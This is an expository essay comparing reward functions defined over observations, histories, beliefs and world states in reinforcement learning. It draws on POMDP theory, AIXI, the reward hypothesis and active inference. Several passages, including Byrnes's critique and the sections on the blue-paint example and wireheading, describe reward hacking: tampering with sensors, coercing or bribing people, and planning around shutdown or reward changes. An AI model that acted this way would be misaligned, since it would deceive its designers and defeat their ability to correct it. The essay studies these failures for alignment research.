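# Should a learning agent's reward be defined over its observations or over the world it acts on?

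## What a reward can be a function of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that yield a high total reward. The reward is a number produced by a rule that the designer supplies. Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of animal learning, where reinforcement is an event that follows a response and makes the animal more likely to repeat it in the same situation.

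A reward function needs an input. A robot's designer could reward the robot for what its camera shows, for the actual state of the room, or for what the robot has reason to believe about the room. While the camera works and points the right way, these mostly agree, so the choice makes little difference. But they can differ, and researchers disagree about which one the designer should then want to reward. Some researchers deny that the reward is the agent's goal at all.

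### The loop, and how much of the world gets through it

The standard picture has two boxes. One is the agent, which learns and decides; the other is the environment, meaning everything the agent interacts with. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's widely used textbook, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the traffic between them. At time step $t$ the agent receives a description $S_t$ of its situation and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new description $S_{t+1}$, so that a run looks like

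$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \dots$$

The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over the long run, often with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor below 1 so that an endless sum stays finite. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot that collects empty soda cans gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. According to the chapter, the reward should express what the designer wants done, not how to do it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game.

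A Markov decision process (MDP) formalizes a problem in which the agent can see everything relevant. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as $\langle S, A, T, R\rangle$: a set of world states, a set of actions, a function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action. An agent in an MDP may be very unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in.

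Real machines usually cannot observe the full state of the world they act on. *Planning and acting* gives the example of a robot finding its way around an office building in which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers such cases by adding to an MDP a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ has taken it to state $s'$. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an MDP as the special case in which the observation is the state. In every other case information can be lost, because several states may produce the same observation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) explains that a hidden state affects both the present observation and the next hidden state, so what the agent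 saw long ago can still help it predict what it will see. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends memory, or an estimate of the hidden state, for agents in real systems.

The reward function in a POMDP, as in an MDP, takes world states as input, even though the agent can no longer see them. Kaelbling and colleagues and the 2025 survey both define it this way. The usual formalism therefore already rewards the agent for the state of the world. Common practice appears to differ. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes the typical reward as a function that a person programs to map the agent's "state observations and actions" to a number.

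The word "state" can obscure this difference. Sutton and Barto's chapter allows a state to be anything from raw sensor readings to a symbolic description of the objects in a room, and in its example of a vat of bacteria the states are largely thermocouple readings. A reward written as $R(s)$ may therefore be a function of sensor readings. Asking what a reward should depend on requires separating the world from the agent's readings of it, so from here on $s$ means a world state, which is how things are outside the agent at one step, whether or not the agent can sense them.

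### Four candidates and a pot of blue paint

Suppose a designer wants a robot to gather four blue blocks, scattered around a room among blocks of other colours, into one corner. The robot has a gripper and a camera. It also has a brush and a pot of blue paint left over from another job.

The simplest reward is a function of the current observation, $R(o)$. For example, $R(o)$ could be the fraction of the camera image that is blue.

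A reward can also depend on the history $h$, the full sequence of the robot's actions and observations so far. Let $R(h)$ be 1 if $h$ shows the robot setting all four blue blocks down in the corner, never taking one out again and never using the brush, and 0 otherwise.

A reward on the world state, $R(s)$, is 1 if the four blue blocks are in the corner and 0 if they are not.

The last candidate uses the robot's belief $b$, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each world state $s$ the robot considers possible. The reward is the average of $R(s)$ weighted by those probabilities, $\sum_s b(s)R(s)$. Since $R(s)$ is either 1 or 0 here, the sum is the probability the robot assigns to the blocks being in the corner.

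The table gives illustrative scores, for a robot whose model of the room includes what paint does.

| Situation | $R(o)$ | $R(h)$ | $R(s)$ | $\sum_s b(s)R(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has put the blocks in the corner; the camera is on them | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| The same room, but the camera faces a white wall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| The blocks are scattered; the camera faces a wall the robot has painted blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
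| The robot has gathered the blocks and turned away; a visitor quietly scatters them | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

The observation reward is highest for the painted wall. What a capable robot would do about that is a matter for the case for rewarding what happens in the world; the scores alone show that $R(o)$ ranks the painted wall above the finished job. Nor is this a slip in the choice of rule that a cleverer reading of the image would always repair. Alex Turner, in *against rewards over observations*, imagines a reward function that returns a wise person's considered rating of each camera image. Even this rater cannot say whether an all-black image is good, because that depends on what else is going on. (Turner has since withdrawn the post, on the ground that it treats reward as specifying a goal. The point about the image survives the withdrawal.)

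The history reward detects the painting because the history includes the brush strokes. Histories also let a designer reward things done in the right order. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which an agent is rewarded for sitting on the sofa only if it has been to the toilet first, and sitting down too early ends the episode without a reward. No function of the final observation could express that unless the observation carried a trace of the earlier visit. But in the second and fourth rows of the table, the robot has done and seen exactly the same things, so any function of its history has to give both the same score, even though only one of the rooms is a mess.

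Only $R(s)$ distinguishes those two rooms, but to use it the designer has to decide whether a red block under a coat of blue paint counts as a blue block, which the camera rule doesn't require. The designer also has to consider how the reward reaches the learner. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers a learner whose reward depends on a state it cannot perceive, and reports that the problem is in general unlearnable, even without traps (mistakes that the learner can never undo). For example, two worlds could produce the same observations after every action and differ only in which hidden states are good. If the reward never appears in the learner's data, the learner can't find out from experience which world it is in.

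### Rewarding a belief

The fourth candidate needs more explanation, since rewarding an agent for its beliefs seems to invite self-deception. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example of how correctly updated beliefs change. Four squares lie in a row, and the third is the goal. The other three look identical. The agent starts out equally likely to be on any of those three and tries to step east. This works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, but if a wall at either end blocks the move, it stays where it is. If it does not see the goal after one step, its probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second step east, still without seeing the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, even though every square it has seen looked the same.

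The calculation behind those figures is Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum in the numerator is the probability that the action led to a given state, based on the previous belief. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states that were more likely to produce the agent's observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the model is right, the resulting belief contains all the information in the history about the present state.

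Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the agent seems to earn reward for "merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of how the world changes and how it produces observations. The probabilities are therefore the true chances of being in each state, given the history, and the weighted sum of the rewards is the true expected reward. The agent cannot choose a more favorable belief, because the model and the history determine its belief through Bayes' rule.

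The answer is sound, but it depends entirely on the agent's model being correct. In their paper the agent is given the model, whereas in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) it has to learn the model, including the reward function, from partial data, and its belief is only approximate. If the blue-block robot knew nothing about paint and its camera showed only blue, its best explanation might be a heap of blue blocks right in front of the lens, and the same formula could then give a painted wall a high score.

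Engineers sometimes compute the reward from an estimate of the state for practical reasons. In *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025), the task is to drive a physical system to its zero state with little effort. The reward depends on the full state, but a real controller would have only partial measurements of it. Rewarding the learner according to the true state while it predicted future reward from an estimated one made training unstable wherever the two disagreed, so the method computes the reward from the estimate as well.

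These candidates overlap. The latest observation is the last entry in the history, so every $R(o)$ is also an $R(h)$. Once the model and the starting probabilities are fixed, the history determines the belief, so the belief reward is also a function of the history. If the model is correct, the belief reward is the expected value of $R(s)$ given everything the agent has done and seen. Only $R(s)$ can differ between two situations in which the agent has the same history. A sensor-based objective takes only observations as input, and a world-based objective takes world states.

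### Where the number comes from, and what it is about

Sutton and Barto's chapter treats whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, so the boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". A robot's motors and sensors fall on the environment's side, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton. The reward computation falls there too because it defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite its task at will would not have one. This placement does not imply that reward is a fact about the outside world, though readers can easily take it that way. It is also a stipulation about the model, and a physical robot may still be able to influence the device that computes its reward.

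Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same idea to animals. The agent in the diagram is only the part of an animal that learns from reward. The "critic", which turns states into reward signals, is in the animal's nervous system but still counts as part of the learner's environment. Barto therefore divides the environment into an external one outside the skin and an internal one inside it, and holds that all reward signals arise in the internal one. A pat on the head, drinking when thirsty, or recalling a memory can trigger such a signal.

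The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* objects to modelling reward as part of the environment. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) say the field neglects questions such as where the boundary between agent and environment lies because it has no standard model of an agent. Haas's guide for philosophers, *Reinforcement learning*, quotes the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield on the difficulty in biology. Animals don't receive points as video game players do, and no known channel brings them rewards separately from the ordinary senses. An animal that eats an apple gets the taste and has to work out for itself what the taste is worth.

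Where a reward is computed does not determine what it is about. A server down the hall that counts blue pixels in the robot's video feed is outside the robot, but its output is about the camera image. A chip inside the robot that works out the positions of the blocks is about the room. A reward is a function of the observation if any two situations with the same image must get the same score, even when the rooms differ, and a function of the world state if any two situations with the same room must get the same score, even when the images differ.

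Older usage blurred the distinction between rewards in the world and the signal an agent receives less than current usage does. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, recalls that psychologists used "reward" mainly for external objects and events that pleased the animal. The word's present meaning, a signal that the agent receives, seems to have become established with the theory of Markov decision processes in the 1960s. Barto would keep both meanings and call the second a "reward signal".

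### Every working reward starts from a measurement

One argument is that the question is empty because no machine can compute $R(s)$ directly from the world. Something has to measure the world first, so every reward anyone has built is a function of sensor readings. *Reward Machines for Deep RL* (2024) describes this problem for designers who write objectives in a formal language, such as rules for how a self-driving car should behave at an intersection. These methods assume a "labelling function" that determines which statements are true in each state of the environment. Outside a simulator, that function has to work from images and other noisy sensor data, and it makes mistakes.

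A reward has to come from a measurement, but the measurement need not be the agent's own, so the reward need not be a function of what the agent's sensors deliver, apart from the reward itself. A scale under the corner of the room, or a person who walks in and counts the blocks, can distinguish two rooms that look the same to the robot. In a simulator, the designer can compute the reward from block positions in the program's memory while giving the learner only images.

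The two kinds of reward also differ in what counts as an error. If the designer wanted a blue image, the painted wall is a success. But if the designer was using the image to learn about the blocks, the same score is a false reading, and the designer has reason to add a second camera or remove the paint. Similarly, a thermometer held over a candle gives a wrong reading because someone meant it to measure the temperature of the room.

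It is harder to say whether this difference ever affects what the robot learns. In training, the robot receives only the reward's numerical value, not the designer's intention. If it never touched the paint during training, and its camera always faced the corner, the image rule and the room rule may have favoured the same behaviour in every episode.

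## The case for rewarding what the agent senses

The case for defining reward over observations starts from the fact that a learner cannot discover a difference between two worlds if that difference never shows up in its data. The blue-block robot therefore has no way to learn to respect such a difference, even if its designer wants it to.

A reward defined over observations also needs no theory of what the world contains. The designer needs only the list of possible sensor readings, which the sensors' builder already has, and doesn't have to define what counts as a blue block. The reward can still be computed if the room is full of objects nobody anticipated, or if the robot later completely revises its model of the room.

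### Reward inside the percept

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run, takes this idea to its limit. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the standard version. At step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t = o_t r_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The agent considers a vast class of programs, each of which assigns probabilities to percepts given the agent's actions. A program $\nu$ gets the starting weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of its shortest description, so simpler programs count for more. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, $\sum_t \gamma_t r_t$.

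The programs AIXI considers only have to predict its percepts, which include the reward. They don't have to represent objects such as rooms or blocks. A designer can therefore set AIXI any task, provided that something converts success into a number and sends it to AIXI as the reward.

But AIXI values reward however it comes about. Wyeth and Hutter think it would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. This is one reason they want a version of AIXI with a different goal.

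### Which goals a sum of rewards can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences over finite histories, and over lotteries that yield one history or another with given probabilities. A history is a string of transitions, each made up of an observation and the action that follows it. The preferences make no reference to the environment, which only limits which histories can occur. Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new:

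1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. The two may be equally good, but there must be a verdict.
2. Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
3. Independence: mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same chance of some third lottery $C$ does not change which of them is better.
4. Continuity: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
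5. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same transition $t$ in front of $A$ and of $B$ multiplies the gap between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

The fifth condition mentions the size of a gap, which preferences alone do not seem to supply. Bowling and colleagues get round this by comparing lotteries. Writing $t\cdot A$ for $A$ with $t$ in front and $\sim$ for "equally good", the condition is

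$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

Their theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some utility function $u$ ranks lotteries by expected utility and satisfies

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

with $u=0$ for the empty history. The reward $r(t)$ depends only on the current transition. The first four conditions would already give a reward of a kind, namely the change in $u$ each time the history grows by a step. But computing that reward can require a perfect memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition is what lets the agent, or whoever rewards it, forget.

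Some ordinary goals fail the test. Suppose a robot should water a plant on exactly one of two days. Considered alone, a day with watering is better than a day without, but after a first day with watering, it is worse. If the robot observes nothing relevant, no reward on (observation, action) pairs can express this goal, because multiplying the gap between two options by a factor that is never negative cannot reverse their order. A moisture sensor fixes this, since the robot can then get 1 for watering dry soil and −1 for watering wet soil. Bowling and colleagues describe the same kind of fix, adding to the state, for a similar counterexample.

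Limits on averages are harder to accommodate. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan $A$ earns 50 and uses 10, plan $B$ earns 80 and uses 14, and plan $C$ earns 30 and uses 6. $A$ is better than $B$ because $B$ breaks the limit. Now suppose the taxi tosses a coin each day to choose between $C$ and one of the other two. Both mixtures respect the limit, but the one with $B$ earns 55 on average and the one with $A$ earns 40, so the mixture with $B$ is better. This reversal violates independence. Abel and colleagues add that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to give up incomparable goals, such as, perhaps, justice and mercy, because completeness requires every pair to be ranked.

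The theorem gives only limited support to sensor-based rewards. Bowling and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a "received" number: the agent can compute it from its own observations, or an outside observer supplies it. They prove a version of the result for the second case too, with preferences over the designer's observations, which can include things the agent never senses. But in both versions, goals are defined as preferences over somebody's observations, so the theorem doesn't cover a designer who wants the blocks in the corner even if nobody ever looks.

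Bowling and colleagues also move from comparing histories to comparing policies. They count one policy as better than another if its histories are better from some length onward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that the preference may switch back and forth for a long time before it settles.

### Giving AIXI a utility over histories

Wyeth and Hutter drop the requirement that value be a sum of rewards. Their agent has a utility function $u$ over entire histories of actions and percepts, and the percepts need not contain a reward. A designer could give it a goal such as "observe a blue corner at step 100, having never used the brush".

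This runs into a difficulty that the reward sum had kept out of sight. Some of AIXI's hypotheses give out: a program may predict a thousand percepts and then compute forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs and remove them. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than the probability of the history so far. If $\nu(x)$ is the probability that a history begins with $x$, the missing part is

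$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_a \nu(xa).$$

If utility is a sum of rewards, the agent can add up the rewards it received before the predictions stopped, but a general utility function needs an explicit rule for valuing a history that ends there.

On one reading, $L_\nu(x)$ is the chance that the agent's interaction with the world ends after $x$, which earlier work called the agent's chance of death. The designer then has to assign a utility to each finite history. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they offer a second reading, on which it represents ignorance. The hypothesis does not specify what follows $x$, so the agent considers every way of spreading the missing probability over the possible continuations and scores a policy by the worst of them. The Choquet integral, which extends the ordinary average to non-additive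 probabilities, computes this score.

Their example of a "perilous" environment shows how much the choice can matter. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a one-in-two chance that the interaction stops before the payment arrives. The discount at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. On the death reading, always choosing action 2 is worth

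$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots\right)=\tfrac23,$$

so the agent plays safe. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest reward there is. The value of action 2 then comes to 4/3, and the agent takes the risk. If a reward of 0 were possible, and none were negative, the worst continuation would pay nothing and the two readings would agree. Wyeth and Hutter prove this in general, which explains why the issue stays hidden in standard AIXI.

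The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. Under certain conditions, an algorithm can approximate the resulting values from below, which is not always possible on the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter admit that this advantage does not justify pessimism about the unknown, and they leave open whether another rule would be better justified.

Some utility functions over histories leave the agent with no best policy. Suppose it can press a button once, for a reward of $1-1/t$ if it presses at step $t$, with no discounting. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is best. To exclude such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require $u$ to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough opening stretch of a history fixes its utility almost exactly. Utilities without an upper bound cause a different problem. In a similar model, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence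 of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that if an agent gives every computable environment some probability and its utility has no computable ceiling, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, because there is always some environment where the utility is large enough to outweigh the low probability.

De Blanc defined utility on sequences of perceptions and called this perhaps the most questionable assumption in his paper. He wrote that it is like assuming a person cares about their perception of their family and not about the family. The same objection applies to Wyeth and Hutter's more general utilities, because they are also functions of the agent's history.

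### Heart rates, exam results and profits

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a practical case for sensed rewards. They criticize the usual way of training language models, in which a person judges whether an answer is good before anyone has seen what it leads to. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue, so their understanding limits its performance.

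"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded" rewards, which are signals that come from the environment after the agent has acted. Candidates include error rates, profit, energy consumption, health metrics and exam results. People can also provide grounded signals. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty does so, whereas an expert who approves the recipe beforehand doesn't. The paper is therefore distinguishing consequences from forecasts, which is different from distinguishing observations from world states. A thermometer reading counts as grounded in this sense, even though it is only an observation.

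Silver and Sutton recognise that an agent rewarded by a single such signal would make a poor general assistant. They suggest that a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the network accordingly. In this "bi-level optimisation", the agent pursues the measured signals and the user's feedback determines which signals those are.

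Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way but argues that the plan for setting its goals fails. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent can earn more reward by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. It can also force the user to exercise, or bribe whoever administers the Spanish exam. A capable planner would also foresee that its programmers might switch it off or change its reward, and would plan around them as it would any other obstacle. In the extreme case, the delusion-box thought experiment, the agent can feed itself whatever observations it likes.

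User feedback is supposed to catch such behaviour. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver imagines that a system asked to make paperclips would notice people's distress and change what it optimises before doing serious harm. Byrnes answers that feedback is one more signal, which the agent can raise by coercing or altering the person who gives it. He also doesn't think the two levels help. He pictures the upper level choosing weights for a hundred measured quantities. If every choice of weights gives a powerful agent a reason to do something terrible, a better way of choosing them doesn't help.

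Silver and Sutton partly address Byrnes's criticism in their preprint. They say people can often correct a misaligned reward step by step, much as they revise the targets they set one another when somebody games them, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". A commenter under Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities. Byrnes expects ordinary trial and error to keep working on systems like those of 2025, but he worries about later agents that can plan around the correction.

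The dispute depends on whether people will still be able to correct the agent when it matters. Byrnes gives examples and offers to break any reward function that someone writes down, though he does not prove that every combination of signals is dangerous. But Silver and Sutton's defence relies on people being able to intervene, and they concede that agents acting on their own for long periods leave fewer opportunities to do so. Their point about human raters holds either way, because measuring what happened to the user's fitness can reveal things that an expert's opinion of the advice would miss, even if the measurement is a poor objective for a powerful optimiser.

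### Preferred observations in active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, also used to build artificial agents, that does without a separate reward. The agent has a model of how hidden states produce observations, and its preferences take the form of a probability distribution over outcomes. An outcome the agent wants is one to which this distribution gives a high probability. The agent favours policies with low expected free energy, $G$, which *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) breaks down into parts. If the agent already knows how states produce observations, two parts remain:

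$$G(\pi)=\text{risk}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here $Q(s\mid\pi)$ is the agent's prediction of the hidden state under policy $\pi$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Risk is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. It has two versions, depending on where the preferences sit:

$$\text{risk over outcomes}=D_{KL}\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big]$$

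$$\text{risk over states}=D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(s)\big]$$

The divergence $D_{KL}[Q\|P]$ is the average of $\log(Q/P)$ under $Q$, and is zero only when the two distributions match. The first version, which defines risk as the divergence between expected and preferred outcomes, is the usual one. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, the standard software used it in 2020. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) and *Normative active inference* (2025), which simulates agents that follow legal norms, also use it. Perceptual control theory similarly holds that organisms act to keep what they sense near a reference value. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), by contrast, defines risk over the paths of external states.

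Suppose the blue-block robot can either try to gather the blocks or paint the wall blue. Gathering succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the blocks scattered in front of a white wall, while painting always works. The camera shows blue if the blocks are gathered or the wall is painted, and white otherwise. If the preferred distribution over states gives 0.98 to gathered blocks, 0.01 to a painted wall and 0.01 to scattered blocks with a white wall, the matching distribution over images gives 0.99 to blue and 0.01 to white.

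| Plan | Risk over outcomes | Risk over states |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the blocks | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Paint the wall | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The robot paints the wall if its preferences are over images and gathers the blocks if they are over states. The ambiguity term doesn't discourage painting, because it measures how unpredictable the image is in a given state. A painted wall reliably looks blue, so ambiguity is zero for both plans.

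When each state produces its own unmistakable observation, a preference over observations is equivalent to a preference over states. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes a special case in which hidden and observed states are interchangeable in this way. In other cases, a preference over states requires a prior theory of the world, which a preference over images let the designer do without. The preference over states works here only because the robot's model has separate states for gathered blocks and painted walls, and because somebody assigned them different preferences.

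### Valuing the interaction itself

Georgeon, Marshall and Gay (2012), in *Interactional Motivation in artificial systems*, go further and remove the goal state. Their agent selects a behaviour for its own sake, and its motivation does not depend on the state of the environment. The basic unit is an interaction, which pairs something the agent tries with the result it gets.

The IDEAL Course's online lesson *Interactional motivation in agents and robots* gives the example of an agent that looks for food. In the reinforcement learning it describes, the designer writes a reward $r(s)$ for states in which the agent has reached food. In interactional motivation, the designer assigns a value $v(i)$, called a valence, to the interaction of biting something and finding that it tastes good. The designer then doesn't have to list the foods, and the agent may discover edible things the designer had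 not thought of.

The smallest working version of this approach, in the IDEAL Course's *Implementation of interactional motivation*, has two interactions, with valences of −1 and +1. After a negative interaction the program switches to the other experiment, and after a positive one it repeats the same experiment. *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2018) tested a learner on a more complex task, in 15 runs of 1,000 time steps. Interactions with negative valence became less frequent as the agent learned to avoid bumping into walls. It kept turning left and right, even though some of those turns also had negative valence, because it needed them to explore. A conventional learner penalised for bumps might well have done the same, so these runs show that the method works but don't show that it is better than conventional learning.

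The approach is mathematically closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than its proponents' contrast with $r(s)$ suggests. A valence on a pair of attempt and result has nearly the same form as Bowling and colleagues' reward on a pair of observation and action. Guillermin and Georgeon (2022), in *Artificial Interactionism*, do identify real differences from a POMDP. The cycle begins with the agent's attempt rather than an observation, and the agent then receives the interaction that actually took place. For example, an agent that tries to touch an object and meets only air records "moved without touching". It builds its picture of its surroundings from these records, and no reward depends on the environment's state.

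This freedom makes the agent hard to direct. Guillermin and Georgeon say the designer can no longer directly specify a goal as a state of the world, because the agent builds its own way of representing its surroundings. Specifying one indirectly might be possible but would be extremely difficult. For the food-seeking agent, anything that tastes good when bitten has the same valence, whether or not it is nourishing. Guillermin and Georgeon recommend the approach for studying how minds develop and for building more autonomous robots, but consider it highly unsuited to assigned tasks.

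## The case for rewarding what happens in the world

The food-seeking agent cannot distinguish nourishing food from harmful food by taste alone, so a designer who wants it to be well nourished needs a reward that depends on something other than taste.

Two arguments generalize this complaint into a case for defining reward on world states. The first applies to any agent that cannot see everything, even one that never tampers with its sensors or its reward. The second is about agents that can alter their own observations. The arguments support different conclusions, but they are easy to confuse because in both the robot ends up with a high score and a room full of scattered blocks.

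### Many rooms, one image

The example of the wise rater of camera images, who could not say whether a black picture was good, comes from Alex Turner's 2019 post *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, which he has since withdrawn. Turner worries not only that designers may pick a bad rule for grading images, but that there may be no good rule to pick. He assumes that the agent is farsighted and can work out the best policy, that it cannot see the whole world at once, and that its reward depends only on what it sees at the moment. Under those conditions, he argues, there could be no reward function for which most of the best policies are ones the designer would want.

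Many states of the world, good and bad, can produce the same image, and $R(o)$ gives them all the same score. A farsighted agent therefore looks for the easiest way to keep producing a high-scoring image. The reward gives it no reason to prefer the states the designer had in mind.

The example of the blue blocks and the paint comes from a summary that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in reply to the post. He notes that a reward for seeing blue might work very well for a robot that could only pick up and move blocks.

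To put numbers on this, suppose the robot earns 1 for every step at which blue fills the camera's view and 0 otherwise, and multiplies a reward at step $t$ by $0.95^t$. It can dab paint on the lens at step 1. Or it can gather the blocks into a heap that fills the view, which takes until step 10. Either way, blue stays in view from then on:

$$V_{\text{lens}}=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}0.95^t=\frac{0.95}{0.05}=19.0\qquad V_{\text{gather}}=\sum_{t=10}^{\infty}0.95^t=\frac{0.95^{10}}{0.05}\approx 12.0$$

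The robot therefore paints the lens. If it instead receives a reward of 1 for each step at which the blocks are actually together in the corner, gathering them is still worth 12.0, but painting the lens is worth 0.

Painting a camera's lens is a kind of tampering because it alters the sensor, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A robot that paints the wall in front of it by step 3 gets 17.1, even though its camera and reward rule both work perfectly.

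These figures depend on the room as much as on the rule. If the paint were in a locked cupboard, so that the robot could not cover the lens before step 15, painting would be worth only 9.3 and the robot would gather the blocks. If there were also a visitor with a 5% chance at each step of permanently knocking the heap over, gathering would be worth only 6.1 and the robot would make the slow trip to the cupboard for the paint. Turner concludes that alignment, the fit between what an agent does and what its designer wants, depends on both the reward function and the environment. To know whether a rule about images is safe, the designer has to know everything the agent might be able to do.

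Shah agrees that designers should avoid rewards on observations. He describes Turner's argument as a more general version of the worry about tampering, because it also covers an agent that can't tamper but is capable enough to find some other plan the designer didn't intend.

Turner contrasts rewards on images with a rule that grades entire histories of the universe, giving 1 to those that lead to something better than the present and 0 to the rest. Nobody can write that rule down or build the wise rater of images, but the comparison assumes we have both. Under that assumption, a rule about the world can be right, but a rule about single images can't. This shows only that $R(s)$ can express a correct reward, not how to find one.

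### How much the argument rules out

Turner lists several limits to his own argument. He thinks grading recent observations together makes little difference unless the number of observations is enormous. Programs that play Atari games often see the last four frames, which may be enough to determine what happens next in those games, though four frames are not enough in a room with visitors and paint. Richer observations probably ease the problem. A robot with cameras on every wall and a scale under the corner would mistake far fewer rooms for one another than a robot with one lens.

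He also exempts methods in which people grade whole trajectories of observations, as in training from human preferences. Earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing fewer messes, which can therefore do well by closing its eyes. They point out that some reward function on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, because a problem with hidden states can be turned into a problem about the agent's beliefs, but that such a reward often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is prohibitively hard to use in practice.

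Turner's argument rules out a reward on observations, $R(o)$, but not, in principle, a reward on histories, $R(h)$. This concedes less than it seems to, because the equivalent reward on histories is the belief reward, $\sum_s b(s)R(s)$. To write it down, the designer needs a model of the world and a rule for which states are good. A designer who does this has defined a goal about the world and then worked out what the evidence for it would look like.

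According to Turner, the problem disappears when the agent can observe everything. The robot would then observe any paint on its lens, and the designer could score it 0. He cites a theorem that, in worlds with finitely many states and no chance events, some reward on the current state makes a desirable policy the only optimal one. However, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) identifies tasks in finite, fully observed problems that no reward on the current transition can capture. One has the structure of an exclusive "or", much like watering a plant on exactly one of two days. The two results are compatible because picking out one good policy is easier than accepting several good policies and no others. The limits on what reward can express in that paper come from grading one step at a time, so observing more of the world would not remove them.

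### Wireheading and the delusion box

If the robot can also get at its own wiring, the result is what researchers call "wireheading", after rat experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes that the rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

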